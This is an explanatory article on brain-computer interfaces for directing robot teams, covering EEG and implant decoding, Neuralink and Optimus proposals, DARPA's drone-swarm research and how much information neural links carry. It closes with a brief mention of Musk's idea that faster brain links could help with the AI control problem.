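# Brain-computer interfaces for controlling several robots: how they work, what limits them, and the safety questions

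## The parts of a brain-computer interface and of a robot team

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and translates it into commands for a device. Most of the research aims to help people with paralysis, who use BCIs to move a cursor, spell out words or drive a robotic arm. Far fewer studies connect one person to several robots at once. *A Low-complexity Brain-computer Interface for High-complexity Robot Swarm Control* (Canal, Diaz-Mercado and colleagues, 2022) divides a BCI into three parts: the hardware that measures brain activity, an algorithm that maps the user's mental commands to control signals, and the machine being controlled. When the user controls a team of robots, additional software has to work out what each robot should do in response to a single command.

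Suppose a person wants to move three small wheeled robots to a doorway using only brain signals. Suresh and Schwager (2016), in *Brain-Swarm Interface (BSI)*, built a system close to this in a laboratory, with one user, one headset and three robots. Their system is a useful example to trace from user to robots, partly because it is simple and partly because the brain controls less of it than the title suggests.

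### From the headset to the wheels

The user wears an off-the-shelf electroencephalography (EEG) headset, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and sends the readings to a computer by radio. The readings also include signals from blinks and jaw clenching, and interference from mains power.

Filtering comes next. *Progress in EEG-Based Brain Robot Interaction Systems* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual filters. A band-pass filter keeps the range of frequencies that contains the wanted signal, and a notch filter removes power-line interference. A spatial filter combines signals from different electrodes. The simplest version subtracts the average of all the electrodes' signals from each one, which removes anything they all share.

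The computer then reduces the cleaned-up trace to a few numbers, a step called feature extraction. If the user is imagining a hand movement, these numbers might be the strength of the signal between 8 and 14 cycles per second over the left and right sides of the brain. An algorithm called the decoder turns these numbers into a command. One common decoder, linear discriminant analysis, treats each set of features as a point in space and finds the flat boundary that best separates the points for two mental states. The side a new point falls on determines the command. The decoder needs labelled examples to place the boundary, so users first complete a calibration session. EEG features drift over time, so a boundary that fitted well during calibration may fit less well later.

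Suresh and Schwager used two decoders. The first is a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that infers an unseen state from a series of noisy observations. It has two states, for the thoughts "aggregate" (draw the robots together) and "disperse". During training, the user alternates between the two thoughts on the cue of a timed slide show. The algorithm finds two patterns in the data, and the order of the slides shows which pattern goes with which thought. After training, the model outputs whichever state is more probable at each moment. It has only these two states, so it outputs one of them even when the user is thinking of neither. The observations are three scores, "engagement", "meditation" and "excitement", that the headset manufacturer's software computes, rather than raw brain signals. An "aggregate" thought can therefore be any mental state that shifts these scores in a repeatable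 way, whether or not the user pictures robots gathering.

The second decoder gets the direction of travel from the user's eye movements. An eyeball acts as a small electrical dipole, so turning it changes the voltage on the nearby skin much more than brain activity does. Most EEG researchers discard this signal as contamination. Suresh and Schwager subtract the reading near one eye from the reading near the other, and treat a large peak as a look to the left and a large trough as a look to the right. In the doorway case, the user would steer the robots toward the door with eye movements and use brain activity only to set how tightly they bunch up to get through it. Suresh and Schwager call the design a hybrid.

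What happens after decoding is specific to robot teams. The computer works out a velocity for each robot from a rule of this form:

velocity of robot *i* = Σ *f*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + *v*, summed over the other robots *j*

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the positions of two robots, and *f* is a push or pull between them, with adjustable strengths for attraction (*a*) and repulsion (*b*). The decoded thought sets *a* and *b*, and the eyes set *v*, which is the same for every robot. All three robots therefore move towards the doorway while *f* holds them in a loose cluster. The computer converts the velocities into motor speeds and sends them to the robots by radio.

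A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a machine can move or be adjusted. If only positions count, three robots on a floor have six degrees of freedom between them, and the 128 robots that Suresh and Schwager also ran in simulation would have 256 on a flat floor. In both cases the user influences four numbers in the rule above (*a*, *b* and the two components of *v*), and the software determines everything else. A single two-way choice fixes both *a* and *b*.

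A robot swarm depends on this kind of filling in. Its robots coordinate by local rules, so one command can change the behaviour of the whole group. Canal and colleagues describe the typical member as a weak robot with limited sensing and computing, which adjusts its own position relative to its neighbours. The three-robot system is a borderline case by that standard, because a central computer receives every robot's position from overhead tracking and sends each robot its motor speeds. The motion may look the same as a swarm's, but a fault in the central computer would affect all three robots at once.

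The user gets feedback by watching the robots, directly or on a video feed. If the robots veer towards a wall, the user looks in the other direction to correct their course. In *HI-GVF* (2025), a scheme for one person guiding several robots, the operator instead gets an overall view from a drone. Some designs let the user check a command before the robots receive it. The system in *BRIEDGE* (2024) displays the decoded command on a screen, and the user decides whether to send it. This presumably slows every command down, but it lets the user catch a decoding error before the robots move.

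A user who steers robots with commands such as "left a bit" has to keep watching and correcting them. Giving a goal such as "go to the doorway" reduces this work, provided the robots can find their own way there. In supervisory control, a person sets such goals and intervenes while the machines carry out the details. *EEG-Driven AR-Robot System for Zero-Touch Grasping Manipulation* (2025) describes an example with one robot. The user moves between targets on a smartphone's augmented-reality display by imagining movements, and the robotic arm then estimates the object's position from camera images and grasps it unaided. In shared autonomy, software combines its own estimate of the goal with the user's input throughout the motion.

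### Where the electrodes go

The headset in the doorway case is the least demanding way to record from a brain, but it gives the poorest signals. Scalp electrodes sit roughly 14 to 20 millimetres from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, according to *Measuring motor intent for BCI control* (Chetty, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), and the bone and skin in between weaken the signals and blur them together. The advantage is that the user avoids surgery. *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* reports virtually no risk of injury, but adds that users need help setting up the equipment every day. A paralysed user needs a carer to fit the cap, and often to gel the electrodes, before giving any commands.

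Electrodes can also go inside a blood vessel. The Stentrode, made by the company Synchron, is a stent (a small mesh tube) that carries 16 electrodes. Surgeons feed it through the jugular vein into a large vein that runs along the top of the brain between the two halves, without opening the skull. A lead runs under the skin to a unit below the collarbone, which sends the signal by infrared to a receiver outside the body. The stent lies about 6 millimetres from the cortex on average, closer than a scalp electrode. But it can only record from tissue beside the vein, where the motor cortex mostly controls the feet (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*).

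Chetty, Bennett and colleagues recorded from a stent and a scalp cap at the same time in one man with ALS, a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The stent generally gave a stronger movement signal per channel in some frequency bands. The cap also picked up signals from his eyes and jaw, while the stent picked up his heartbeat. This is the right comparison to make, and no one had made it in a human before. However, the study had only one participant and some of the researchers are affiliated with Synchron, so it is weak evidence on its own.

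Electrocorticography places a grid of electrodes on the brain's surface, above or below the membrane that covers it. According to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*, it resolves activity at the scale of millimetres. It also picks up less interference from the muscles and eyes than EEG does, but placing the grid requires an operation through the skull.

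Intracortical implants have electrodes that penetrate the cortex and record single neurons or small groups of them. They give more detailed information about movement than any other available method. The surgeon has to open both the skull and the membrane beneath it, which carries a small risk of infection and tissue damage. Signal quality tends to decline over the years, the decoder often needs recalibrating, and many systems still connect the implant to the computer by wire. Edelman and colleagues note that invasive BCIs remain limited to patients in clinical trials. Canal and colleagues and Suresh and Schwager all recorded from the scalp, as one would expect of laboratories that want healthy volunteers to control robots.

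### What the user does to produce a signal

The user has to do something that reliably changes the recording, and the system assigns a meaning to that change. No decoder described so far could detect the thought "I want the robots at the doorway" directly.

In motor imagery, the user imagines a movement without making it. Imagining a right-hand movement weakens certain rhythms over the left side of the brain, and imagining a left-hand movement weakens them over the right, so the decoder can distinguish the two by comparing the sides. The system's designers choose which command each imagined movement represents. Left could mean "turn left", "no", or, in Canal and colleagues' system, "the formation I want comes earlier in the list". Users have to learn the skill, with feedback such as a bar on a screen that grows towards the side the decoder has detected. Mao and colleagues warn that reaching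 the desired level may take months.

In attempted movement, a paralysed user actually tries to make the movement, rather than just imagining it. In a Stentrode trial described in *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, 2025), participants produced the equivalent of a mouse click by trying to press down with both feet, as if on a gas pedal, or by trying to make a fist. This isn't an option for able-bodied operators, who would end up making the movement. Some evidence suggests that imagining a movement produces a weaker signal. The man who wore both the stent and the cap produced smaller changes in both recordings when he only imagined moving his ankle than when he moved it. But because he could still move his ankles, this doesn't show how imagining a movement compares with trying and failing to make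 it.

Visual evoked potentials are brain responses to a visual stimulus. If each option flickers at its own rate, the response at the back of the head shows which one the user is looking at. A display could put one flicker over each robot and another over the doorway, and the user would choose one by looking at it. The drawbacks are that flashing patches fill the user's field of view, and that the user spends time looking at options that could be spent watching the robots. A related method, the P300, flashes the options in random order and detects the response that comes about 300 milliseconds after the option the user is waiting for flashes.

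Attempted speech is the newest of these routes. The user tries to say words, and the decoder turns the resulting brain activity into text or a synthetic voice. So far this has relied on implants, and researchers have decoded speech from electrodes both on the brain's surface and inside the cortex. Attempted speech is attractive for controlling a robot team because the user could name a place directly, for example by trying to say "doorway", instead of selecting it from a menu by imagining left-hand and right-hand movements.

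### Four arrangements of person and robot

Descriptions of "brain-controlled robots" run together four arrangements that make very different demands on the link.

Most commonly, the user acts as an outside operator who tells one machine where to go. *Noninvasive Human-Computer Interface Methods and Applications for Robotic Control* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists several examples, including a quadcopter that users flew through three-dimensional space and a telepresence robot that handled its own navigation.

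Inhabiting a robot's body depends on the user's viewpoint and on which of the user's limbs corresponds to which of the robot's. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wore a head-mounted display showing a robot's hands from the robot's own position. When they imagined grasping with their left or right hand, the robot's corresponding hand moved. A user can also steer a humanoid robot without inhabiting it, as in *Humanoid Robot Walking in Maze Controlled by SSVEP-BCI*, where people used visual evoked potentials to walk one through a maze. Inhabiting a body does not require controlling all its joints. The people in the experiment Mao and colleagues describe saw the robot's hands as their own, but they chose only between left and right.

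In the doorway example so far, the user commands the group as one unit. Each command refers to a property of the whole group, such as where its centre is or how widely it spreads. Canal and colleagues let the operator choose a formation by its horizontal position, vertical position, number of sides and size, and the number of properties stays the same however many robots make up the shape. The University of Delaware's *Brain-Swarm Interaction and Control Interfaces* describes a similar system that turns EEG into collective swarm behaviour, with a joystick used alongside. The operator cannot use a group command to send one particular robot somewhere else.

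Directing several robots individually lets each do a different job. For example, one can go through a doorway while another holds the door and a third stays behind to watch the corridor. Each command must then specify a robot as well as an instruction. In *Electroencephalography as implicit communication channel for proximal interaction*, Mondada, Karim and Mondada describe a system that uses the brain's response to a blinking stimulus to select the robot the operator is looking at. The number of possible choices grows quickly with the number of robots. If each robot can carry out any of four instructions, a group command is a choice among four, but directing three robots separately means choosing among 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations.

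A robot team can have several users, each steering one robot. In the test that *BRIEDGE* describes, three people each wear a different headset. One controls a wheeled robot, another a mechanical arm and the third a drone, and the robots cooperate on a delivery.

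## What has been proposed, and for whom

The best-known plan to connect a human brain to a humanoid robot pairs one person with one robot. It would link the N1, an intracortical implant made by Neuralink, to Optimus, a humanoid robot that Tesla is developing. Elon Musk runs both companies. Plans for one person to direct many machines have different backers and are meant for different users. The US military has funded research on brain interfaces that healthy service members might use to control drones, and some robotics researchers want a more flexible way to steer a swarm.

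How well a brain-computer interface has to work depends heavily on the user. A person who cannot move their arms might reasonably accept brain surgery to gain slow control of a robotic arm. A drone operator with two working hands already has a joystick, so the interface would have to work better than the joystick, and probably without surgery.

### A robotic body for people who are paralysed or have lost limbs

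In July 2023, Musk proposed to Tesla's investors combining a Neuralink implant with robotic arms or legs for people who had lost their own, to give them "basically a cyborg body that is incredibly capable" (Hetzner, *Elon Musk wants Tesla and Neuralink to build a cyborg body*, 2023). He thought the limbs might eventually be better than biological ones. Hetzner pointed out that the companies were some way from demonstrating this. Tesla had only started to conceive a humanoid robot in 2021, and Neuralink had received permission for its first human trial two months before Musk spoke.

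According to Teslarati, a news site that follows Musk's companies, he said in July 2024 that an Optimus arm or legs could connect to the implant and receive the motor commands meant for missing limbs. Tesla North's *Neuralink Summer 2025 Update* (2025) reports that by June 2025 he was also talking about control of a whole Optimus robot.

The same implant might drive either a replacement limb or a whole robot, but the two are different machines. A robotic leg has to attach to the user's body, carry their weight and react fast enough to stop them falling. An Optimus robot is separate from its user, who could be in another room, and its own software could keep it upright. The separate robot seems the better fit for someone paralysed from the neck down, who still has their limbs and so has nowhere to attach a replacement. An amputee would more likely want the leg.

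The price of about $60,000 that circulated in 2026 is older than it looks. Jin (2026), in *Neuralink + Optimus = кибер-тело за $60 000*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Musk expects the finished system to cost about that much and paralysed people to be the first to benefit. Jin credits only an X account called XFreeze, and does not say where or when Musk made the remark. Hetzner's article, though, was already describing a plan to build the "sixty-thousand-dollar man" in July 2023. The phrase is a play on *The Six Million Dollar Man*, a 1970s television series about an injured test pilot with bionic implants. (Jin takes the reference to be to an episode of the cartoon *Futurama*, which suggests that the remark had passed through a few hands.)

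The figure dates from before Neuralink had implanted its device in anyone. It looks more like the second half of a joke about the television series than a calculation of costs. It isn't a reliable guide to the price, because neither article breaks it down or says whether it would cover the implant, the operation and years of follow-up as well as the robotic parts.

The intended user also changed between the two articles. In 2023 Musk spoke of amputees. Jin's article puts paralysed people first, but its example is someone who has lost their legs and controls robotic ones by thought. It also describes a plan to add sensory feedback involving the somatosensory cortex, the part of the brain that handles touch. This would give users another way to judge what a robot is doing, since those described so far have relied mainly on watching it.

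Musk has a second plan for paralysed people that needs no robot. According to NDTV's *Full Body Functionality Is Possible*, he said in January 2026 that he was confident Neuralink could restore "full body functionality" by carrying signals from the cortex past the damaged part of the neck or spine, so that users could move their own arms and legs. Musk called this possible "from a physics standpoint", which leaves most medical questions open. If it worked, many people with spinal injuries would have much less use for a robotic body. It would not help amputees, and would probably do little for people with ALS, who lose the nerve cells needed to pass the signal on.

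### What exists so far, and what has a date

Neuralink's demonstrations with robots have involved an arm rather than a whole body. In November 2024 the company announced a trial in which people with the N1 implant would control an assistive robotic arm. Barrow Neurological Institute's *Barrow Patient Begins to Reclaim Independence With Neuralink Robotic Arm* identifies the first person to control the arm as Alex, the second person to receive the implant. Neuralink said in June 2025 that it was working with Tesla on a robotic limb he could use in daily life. By January 2026 the company had 21 users, one of whom had fed himself with a robotic arm, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

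All of this is still research. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes the British trial as an early feasibility study of whether the implant is safe and works. It is for people with severe neurological conditions such as spinal cord injury and motor neurone disease. Before Neuralink can apply to sell the implant in the United States, it must finalize the design and run a larger trial with 20 to 40 patients.

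The company's published dates are for the implant. Huanqiu's *马斯克公布脑机接口重大进展,“未来有望控制人形机器人*, a Chinese news report on the June 2025 presentation, lists 3,000 electrodes in 2026, 10,000 in 2027 and more than 25,000 in 2028, compared with 1,024 in the N1. From 2027 a user might also have several implants at once, in the brain areas for movement, speech and vision. The report describes control of a humanoid as a future possibility and gives no year for it. More electrodes would let the decoder draw on more neurons, but controlling a robotic body also has other requirements.

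dev.ua, a technology site, considers full interaction with a robot like Optimus to be a long way off. It cites the need for a stable signal, the risks of surgery and the lack of transparent testing protocols. The worry about stability has some basis, since the first recipient said publicly that his implant worked worse after a few months, and Neuralink then reported that adjustments had improved it. A cursor that drifts is a nuisance. The same drift in a robot strong enough to lift its user could injure them.

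The robot is also unfinished. Musk wants the public to be able to buy an Optimus by late 2027, a date Tesla has not confirmed, according to Teslarati's *Why Elon Musk’s target date for buying an Optimus robot is harder than it sounds*. He expects production to be very slow at first. At an event in Texas in autumn 2026, he called the fine motor skills of the hands "shockingly difficult". One problem is combining precision with force, as in driving a small screw into wood. Another is making touch sensors that don't break after a few thousand cycles, which would take only a couple of weeks at a few hundred grasps a day.

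For a paralysed user the hands may matter more than any other part of the robot. *The Merge*, Vance's profile of Noland Arbaugh, describes the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, in January 2024. Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, hoped to browse the web, send texts and play video games again, and he liked the idea of becoming a cyborg. He also felt that he was a burden on his family: "I just draw in resources," he told Vance, "and give nothing out." The implant lets him play chess on a laptop, but photographs in the profile show someone feeding him at the dinner table and a woman helping him in a sling that lifts him above his bed. A robot with good enough hands might be able to do these jobs, which a cursor can't. This is a much better argument for the proposal than Musk's talk of "cybernetic superpowers".

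The superpowers Musk describes are closer to his plans for healthy people. Neuralink's president intends to start implanting the device in able-bodied users by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes Musk's long-term aspiration as "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence", so that governments and large corporations do not have a monopoly on AI. To justify surgery for a healthy person, the implant would have to offer something that hands, a voice and a screen don't, and a robot that takes spoken instructions would already provide much of what Musk describes. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Musk has also suggested Neuralink could copy an approximate snapshot of a person's mind into an Optimus robot within twenty years, an idea the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis called "bad science fiction".

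### Drone swarms for able-bodied soldiers

In all of Musk's versions, one person gets one body or part of one. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, has considered letting one person control many machines. It announced its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme in March 2018 and chose six research teams the following year. DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) identifies able-bodied service members as the intended users. They would wear the interface rather than have it implanted, and might use it to control swarms of drones, run cyber defences or work with computers on several tasks at once.

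Al Emondi, who managed the programme, justified it by arguing that drones, artificial intelligence and cyber operations may make future conflicts unfold too quickly for people to manage with current technology. He said a brain interface that didn't require surgery could let commanders "remain meaningfully involved".

A brain link might shorten the time between making a decision and sending it to the drones, but it would not obviously shorten the time a commander needs to work out what forty drones are doing and decide what they should do next. If most of the delay comes from understanding the situation, replacing the joystick saves very little, and a commander who approves decisions faster than they can follow them is only nominally involved. DARPA wanted interfaces that work in both directions, so in principle they could also help by delivering information to the commander's brain. However,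 the announcement contains no estimate of how much time either direction would save.

DARPA had spent 18 years working on implants, which led to treatments for depression and prosthetic limbs that restored a sense of touch. Because surgery is risky, only volunteers with a medical need had used the implants. Healthy soldiers have no such need, so N3 looked for ways to get a detailed signal out of the head without surgery.

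Some teams worked on devices that stay outside the body. Teledyne Scientific, for example, planned to detect the brain's weak magnetic fields with tiny sensors and to send signals back with focused ultrasound. Carnegie Mellon University planned to use ultrasound to guide light into and out of the brain. Others took what DARPA called a "minutely invasive" route. The research institute Battelle planned to deliver tiny particles to chosen neurons without surgery. The particles would convert the neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones that a device outside the head could detect.

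Emondi compared the result to protective gear, since a soldier would put on a headset for a mission and set it aside afterwards. That comparison fits Teledyne's design better than Rice University's. The Rice team planned to send signals to the brain using what DARPA called a magneto-genetic approach, which makes neurons sensitive to magnetic fields. The neurons would presumably stay changed for some time after the mission. So even without surgery, it may not be acceptable to ask healthy people to use the interface, especially people who take orders. DARPA arranged for independent legal and ethical experts to advise on the work, and for federal regulators to help the teams prepare for human trials.

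N3 was due to last four years, with human trials in the final phase. DARPA set no date for a brain-controlled swarm, and said only that the interfaces "could ultimately enable" one. All six projects involved recording from the brain, sending signals to it, or both. The Palo Alto Research Center's device was designed only to send signals to the brain, so it could not by itself have carried a command to a drone. None of the project descriptions mentions the software that would turn a commander's brain activity into instructions for each aircraft. The announcement is therefore good evidence that DARPA wanted brain-controlled swarms, but it gives very little reason to think anyone knew how to build one.

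### Why swarm researchers want a brain link

Suresh and Schwager, who built the three-robot system described earlier, admit that the uses of a brain-swarm interface "may be less obvious" than those of a brain-controlled wheelchair or prosthetic limb, but they give two reasons for wanting one.

The researchers hope a swarm of robots could help people with limited mobility handle objects around them. A swarm could rearrange itself to suit objects of different shapes and sizes, or split up to do several jobs at once, which a single robotic arm can't do. In their experiment, however, the three robots didn't pick anything up. A user who couldn't move their eyes would be able to gather and scatter the robots but not send them anywhere, while a user with good eye control could presumably steer them with an ordinary eye tracker, without the EEG headset.

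The second reason applies to any operator. People have mostly steered swarms with joysticks, which have few degrees of freedom, while a swarm has many. Suresh and Schwager write that the brain has "an enormous potential" to influence more of the swarm's degrees of freedom. They imagine users using thought to shape a swarm or divide it into smaller groups.

However, the brain's complexity is a poor guide to how much of its activity a headset can pick up. A joystick with one button could give every command that Suresh and Schwager's system took from the user's brain and eyes. For an able-bodied user, the argument therefore depends on much better decoders than theirs. They call their system "a small step" towards the vision and are careful not to promise such decoders by any particular date.

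## How much information a neural link carries

How much information a swarm operator can convey through a brain link, and how quickly, determines whether the link can offer more than a one-button joystick. Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. The information transfer rate is the number of bits a user conveys per second or per minute, after allowing for errors.

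### Bits per selection

For an interface that offers a fixed menu of commands, the standard formula is:

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(*N* − 1))

Here *B* is the number of bits per selection, *N* is the number of options, and *P* is the accuracy, the probability that the decoder picks the option the user wanted. The term log₂ *N* is the number of bits each selection would carry if the decoder made no errors. The rest of the formula subtracts the information lost to errors. If the decoder does no better than guessing, so that *P* = 1/*N*, all the information is lost and *B* is zero.

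Suppose the user steering robots to the doorway has four commands (forward, left, right and stop), the decoder gets 90% of them right, and each selection takes four seconds. The first term is 2 and the other two are about −0.14 and −0.49, which leaves 1.37 bits per selection, or 0.34 bits per second. To give three robots a separate command each, the same user would need three selections, or 12 seconds, and the chance of getting all three right would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%.

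Similar bit rates can come with very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose the user makes a selection every two seconds instead, but accuracy drops to 70%. The formula gives 0.64 bits per selection, or 0.32 bits per second, which is almost the same as before. But the robots receive nine wrong commands a minute instead of one or two. Someone spelling out a message can fix wrong letters afterward, but a robot may hit something before the user can correct a wrong command.

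The formula also assumes that all options are equally likely, that the decoder is equally good at recognising each one, and that its mistakes are spread evenly among the others. Someone steering robots down a long corridor wants "forward" most of the time, so their selections carry less information than the formula gives. The formula also leaves out the time when the user wants none of the options, which for a robot operator could be most of the day.

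With scalp EEG, the rate depends heavily on what the user does to produce the signal. Imagining a left-hand or right-hand movement gives two options, and at 90% accuracy each selection carries 0.53 bits. Looking at one of 40 flickering options on a screen would carry 4.3 bits per selection at the same accuracy, or about 2.2 bits per second if each selection took two seconds. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and 90% accuracy is much harder to maintain with 40 options than with two. A visual display can still carry more information than motor imagery if the operator needs 40 different commands.

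### The fastest links so far

The highest rates people have reached with a cursor come from implants. Three participants in a 2017 Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, from the enthusiast site ElonX, reports that Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first user, later reached 9.51 bits per second. According to Tesla North, Neuralink says that several participants have since passed the 8 to 10 bits per second typical of an able-bodied person with a mouse, and that one of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week.

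If that is right, a paralysed person can now point and click about as fast as anyone else. But these are personal bests that the company chose to announce. It would be more useful to know how fast a typical user is day to day.

Speech decoders produce text, so researchers usually report words per minute and the percentage of words the decoder gets wrong. On 28 October 2026, Neuralink announced that a participant with ALS had reached 75 words per minute in the first week of use, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The Chinese business site Huxiu compares this with earlier university results in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* ("Musk, who got ALS patients to speak, is not yet in first place", 2026). Another group, BrainGate, decoded attempted finger movements on a keyboard. Its faster participant typed 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows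 people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

To make these results comparable, the table converts them to bit rates using the method in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024). It counts five characters per word and only one bit per character, because English is so predictable that each letter adds little information. The bit rates ignore errors, so they slightly overstate the performance of the accurate systems and greatly overstate that of the others.

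| System | Words per minute | Words wrong | People behind the figure | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF speech decoder (2023) | 78 | 25.5% | 1 | 6.5 |
| Neuralink speech decoder (2026) | 75 | 5.8% | 1 | 6.3 |
| Stanford speech decoder (2023) | 62 | 23.8% | 1 | 5.2 |
| UC Davis speech decoder (2024) | 31.6 | 2.5% | 1 | 2.6 |
| BrainGate keyboard (2026) | 22 | 1.6% | 1 of 2 | 1.8 |

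Neuralink's result is believable, since two university teams had already reached similar speeds and a third had reached better accuracy. Combining that speed and accuracy would be new. However, the many news reports all rely on the company's announcement, so they don't confirm one another. iFeng's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that Neuralink has not published a peer-reviewed paper or described the test. Huxiu adds that 75 could be the average or the peak speed, and that the participant may have known the sentences beforehand. Reading a sentence off a screen is easier than thinking of one, and it lets the researchers know exactly which words the decoder should have produced.

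The trial will not settle the matter soon. Its planned enrollment is about six people, and its main purpose is to count harms from the device or the operation over 12 months. How well participants speak is a secondary measure.

The UC Davis decoder was less than half as fast, but there is much better evidence that someone can use it long term. That matters more to anyone who would depend on a brain link than a record from the first week. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) reports that its user, Casey Harrell, held over 248 hours of conversation at his own pace during a study of 84 sessions over 32 weeks. By June 2026, according to Huxiu, a UC Davis participant had used such an interface at home for 19 months and more than 3,800 hours, producing over 180,000 sentences.

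An error rate of 5.8% is probably tolerable in conversation, because the listener can guess what an occasional wrong word should have been. But if errors are independent, about one in four five-word instructions to a robot would contain at least one. An error in "please" would be harmless, while "left" in place of "right" could send the robot the wrong way.

### Bits, words and electrodes

A cursor user with 10 bits per second cannot give five times as many robot commands as one with 2 bits per second. In a typical cursor test, the user clicks on whichever square of a grid lights up. If the grid has 30 rows and 30 columns, a correct click carries almost 10 bits, so one click a second gives almost 10 bits per second. A choice among four robot commands needs only 2 bits, but the user still clicks only about once a second. The extra bits come from precise pointing, which helps the user show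 the robots a spot on a map but doesn't help in choosing between left and right.

Words per minute are also hard to convert to bits per second, because the result depends on how much information each word is assumed to carry. By Zheng and Meister's method, Neuralink's 75 words per minute comes to about 6 bits per second. Treating each word as a free choice among all 125,000 in the vocabulary gives 17 bits per word, or 21 bits per second for the same speech. Zheng and Meister's method is better for ordinary English, because most of those words would make no sense in any given place.

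Speech decoders depend on this predictability too. The UC Davis system lists the 100 most likely sentences and uses a large language model to help rank them, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*. This helps with everyday conversation, but the system might mistake an unusual instruction to a robot for a more ordinary sentence that sounds similar.

The number of electrodes is an even poorer measure of how much a user can convey. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the signals an interface can record, the mental states a decoder can tell apart, and what the user can select, confirm and express. Increasing one of these doesn't increase the next by the same amount. Ten thousand electrodes might mostly record activity that is unrelated to the robots or already picked up by the first thousand.

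More electrodes can still help, because the signal for "left" is spread across many noisy neurons and recording more of them lets the decoder recognise it more reliably. Jiang argues that recovering even a slow stream of commands may take far more raw data than the commands contain. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, makes the same point by comparing the implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp photograph to read the few characters on a licence plate.

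People can easily mix up these measures, as Paradromics' own publications show. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) reports over 200 bits per second for the company's implant, and estimates about 10 for electrodes on the brain's surface and about 1 for electrodes in a blood vessel. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes the implant as over 20 times faster than the first reported performance of systems like Neuralink's.

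But Paradromics's figure of 200 bits per second comes from a preclinical benchmark of how much information the device can extract from a brain, while Neuralink's figures come from people deciding where to click. A fair comparison would test both implants the same way, and Paradromics invites other companies to use its benchmark. Until they do, 200 bits per second is a promising hardware result but very little evidence of how fast anyone could direct a robot.

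### Why performance changes over hours and days

A user's rate also varies from hour to hour. Imagining the same movement hundreds of times is tiring, and a user whose attention wanders produces a weaker or less consistent signal. With a scalp headset, the gel dries out and the cap shifts. The next morning, a carer may put the cap back a few millimetres out of place.

Implanted electrodes also move. GeekWeek's *Robot Neuralink zmienia chirurgię mózgu. Musk chce leczyć setki pacjentów* notes that heartbeat and breathing shift the brain tissue by microscopic amounts, which makes the electrode threads hard to place in surgery. After surgery, a small movement can take an electrode out of range of one neuron and into range of its neighbour. The body also forms scar tissue around the implant, which weakens the signal over time. GeekWeek adds that nobody has yet shown an implant like Neuralink's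 to be stable over decades.

Any of these changes can leave the decoder mismatched to the signals. A simple cursor decoder compares the activity of neurons that fire more when the user wants to go right with the activity of those that fire more when the user wants to go left. If several of the "right" neurons drop out, the cursor drifts left even though the user's intention hasn't changed. Users may learn to compensate by aiming further right, but making that correction themselves is tiring.

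In the best-known example, about 85% of the threads in Arbaugh's implant slipped out of the brain tissue, according to GeekWeek. Popular Science reports that 10 to 15% of his electrodes were still working, compared with 39% in the second participant. Neuralink changed the decoding software rather than operating again. ElonX reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second 133 days after surgery with only 15% of the electrodes active, or roughly 150 of the N1's 1,024.

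His recovery shows that controlling a cursor doesn't require most of the implant's electrodes, and that good software can make up for the loss of many of them. The lost electrodes could still matter for controlling a robotic hand, which involves far more than a cursor's two dimensions and a click. The retraction was also a failure in the first person to receive the device, and Neuralink had to work around it with no guarantee that the remaining threads would stay in place.

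The usual remedy for drift is recalibration, in which the user follows prompts for another session. Harrell's first session took 30 minutes and gave 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary. After another 1.4 hours of training data, the system reached 90.2% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and further data raised that to 97.5%. Nadine Yehya of UC Davis says the system was updated continuously to keep its decoding accurate.

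Updating the decoder in the background saves the user from stopping, but the software then has to infer what the user meant without a prompt. In speech, it can learn from sentences the user has confirmed. With a cursor, it can assume the user was heading for the target they eventually clicked. This is harder with robots, because if their own software did part of the steering, their arrival at a doorway isn't good evidence that the user wanted them there. A decoder that learned from it might adapt to how that software steers instead of to the user's intentions.

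### Would a faster link help people control AI?

Musk's main reason for wanting a faster link has always gone beyond controlling cursors. In a 2017 speech in Dubai, quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he suggested that a high-speed connection to the brain might solve the control problem, which is the problem of ensuring that an AI system more capable than people keeps doing what they intend. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) quotes his October 2026 prediction that within a few years the link's output will far exceed the fastest human speech or typing.

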